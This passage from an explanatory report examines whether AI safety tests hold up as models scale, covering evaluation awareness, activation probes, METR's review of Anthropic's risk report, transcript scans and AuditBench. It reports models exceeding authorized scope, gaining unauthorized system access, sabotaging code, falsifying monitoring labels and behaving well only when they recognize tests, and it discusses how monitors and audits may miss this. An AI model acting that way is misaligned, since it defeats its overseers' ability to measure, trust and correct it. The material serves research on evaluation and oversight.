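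With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of about 0.025, so the drop between the 3B and 7B Qwen models and the decline in Gemma are probably real. The differences among the three largest Qwen models are less certain. The smooth curve does not seem to be a general law. However, neither study tested a model larger than 70 billion parameters. A probe may also separate two kinds of prompt even if the model doesn't act on the difference.

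The best layer for the probe also differed between model sizes. It was almost at the end of the network in the 3B Qwen model and almost at the beginning in the 14B model. Anyone who tuned such a probe on the small model and reused it at the same relative depth in the large one would be looking in the wrong place, so the probe itself can fail to transfer to larger models.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, offer one reason why safety tests that work on small models might fail on larger ones. In six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the smaller ones recognized tests by the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation. Removing telltale formatting could therefore hide a test from a small model but not from a larger one. The researchers also tried to suppress both the outward cues and the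 model's internal signal that it was being tested. This changed behavior in an average of 70.58% of cases on 200 prompts that models readily recognized as tests.

Most of the evidence on the most capable models comes from their developers. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may be a real improvement, but OpenAI acknowledges in GPT-6 Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

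The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026 and quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but an equal score is less reassuring if the model recognized more of the tests. AISI's replays are similarly ambiguous because newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test.

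A made-up example shows how this could mislead a search. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognizes. Then

measured misbehavior = (1 − share of tests recognized) × true misbehavior.

A hypothetical model misbehaves 20% of the time before training. Recipe A halves this rate and doesn't affect how often the model recognizes tests. Recipe B's only effect is to teach a capable model what tests look like, so that it recognizes 80% of them.

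| | True misbehavior | Measured on a small model that recognizes no tests | Measured on the capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Recipe B | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Here, tests on the small model rank the recipes correctly, but tests on the larger model reverse the order. Testing finalists at a larger size is good practice for optimizers, but for alignment recipes it can lead to a worse choice if the larger model recognizes the tests.

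### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training.

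They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the risk report, whereas METR's March 2026 review of an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, also used METR's own measurements of the model. Anthropic could veto or redact the October review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

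A model's limited capability is a poor reason to trust a training recipe that will later be used on a stronger model, because scaling up removes that safeguard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts.

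### How often do the checks work?

Safety tests are still useful, and researchers keep finding new failures with them, including in the most capable models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several developers that sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. Audits are also becoming more realistic. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a measure of how easily audit transcripts can be told apart from real use, and an experiment that gave the auditor real deployment resources to reduce the difference.

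Records of what models actually did are harder to criticize as unrealistic. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR.

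It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging but doesn't establish a high detection rate. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like. Unauthorized access also leaves traces that a program can search for, such as suspicious web addresses. A misleading answer to a user doesn't contain these, so the same approach would be less useful for uncovering a training recipe that had made a model subtly dishonest.

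Monitors that read a model's reasoning could help with that. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers, but it reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can reveal information that the model doesn't express. When Manek asked the 3B Qwen model to identify tests, it did no better than guessing, but its activations separated tests from other prompts better than those of any other Qwen model. A probe that reads a model's activations could warn researchers that the model may be treating a test differently, even if its output never mentions this. As Manek notes, researchers would have to alter the activations to find out whether the model uses this information.

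To learn how often a test misses a fault, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They can train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then see whether auditors who haven't been told about the behavior can find it. AuditBench, which Anthropic released in March 2026, contains 56 language models with hidden behaviors for this purpose. In an earlier trial, Anthropic's audits caught a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A quiet failure would be harder to find, and faults that researchers implant may be easier to spot than faults that arise by accident.

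The same method could show whether a test keeps working as models grow. Researchers could implant the same fault in models of several sizes and measure how often the test finds it at each size. Suppose a discovered recipe has a 20% chance of containing a hidden fault, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of such faults in a small model, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to 2.4%. If it catches only 40% in a large model, a clean result lowers the chance only to 13%.
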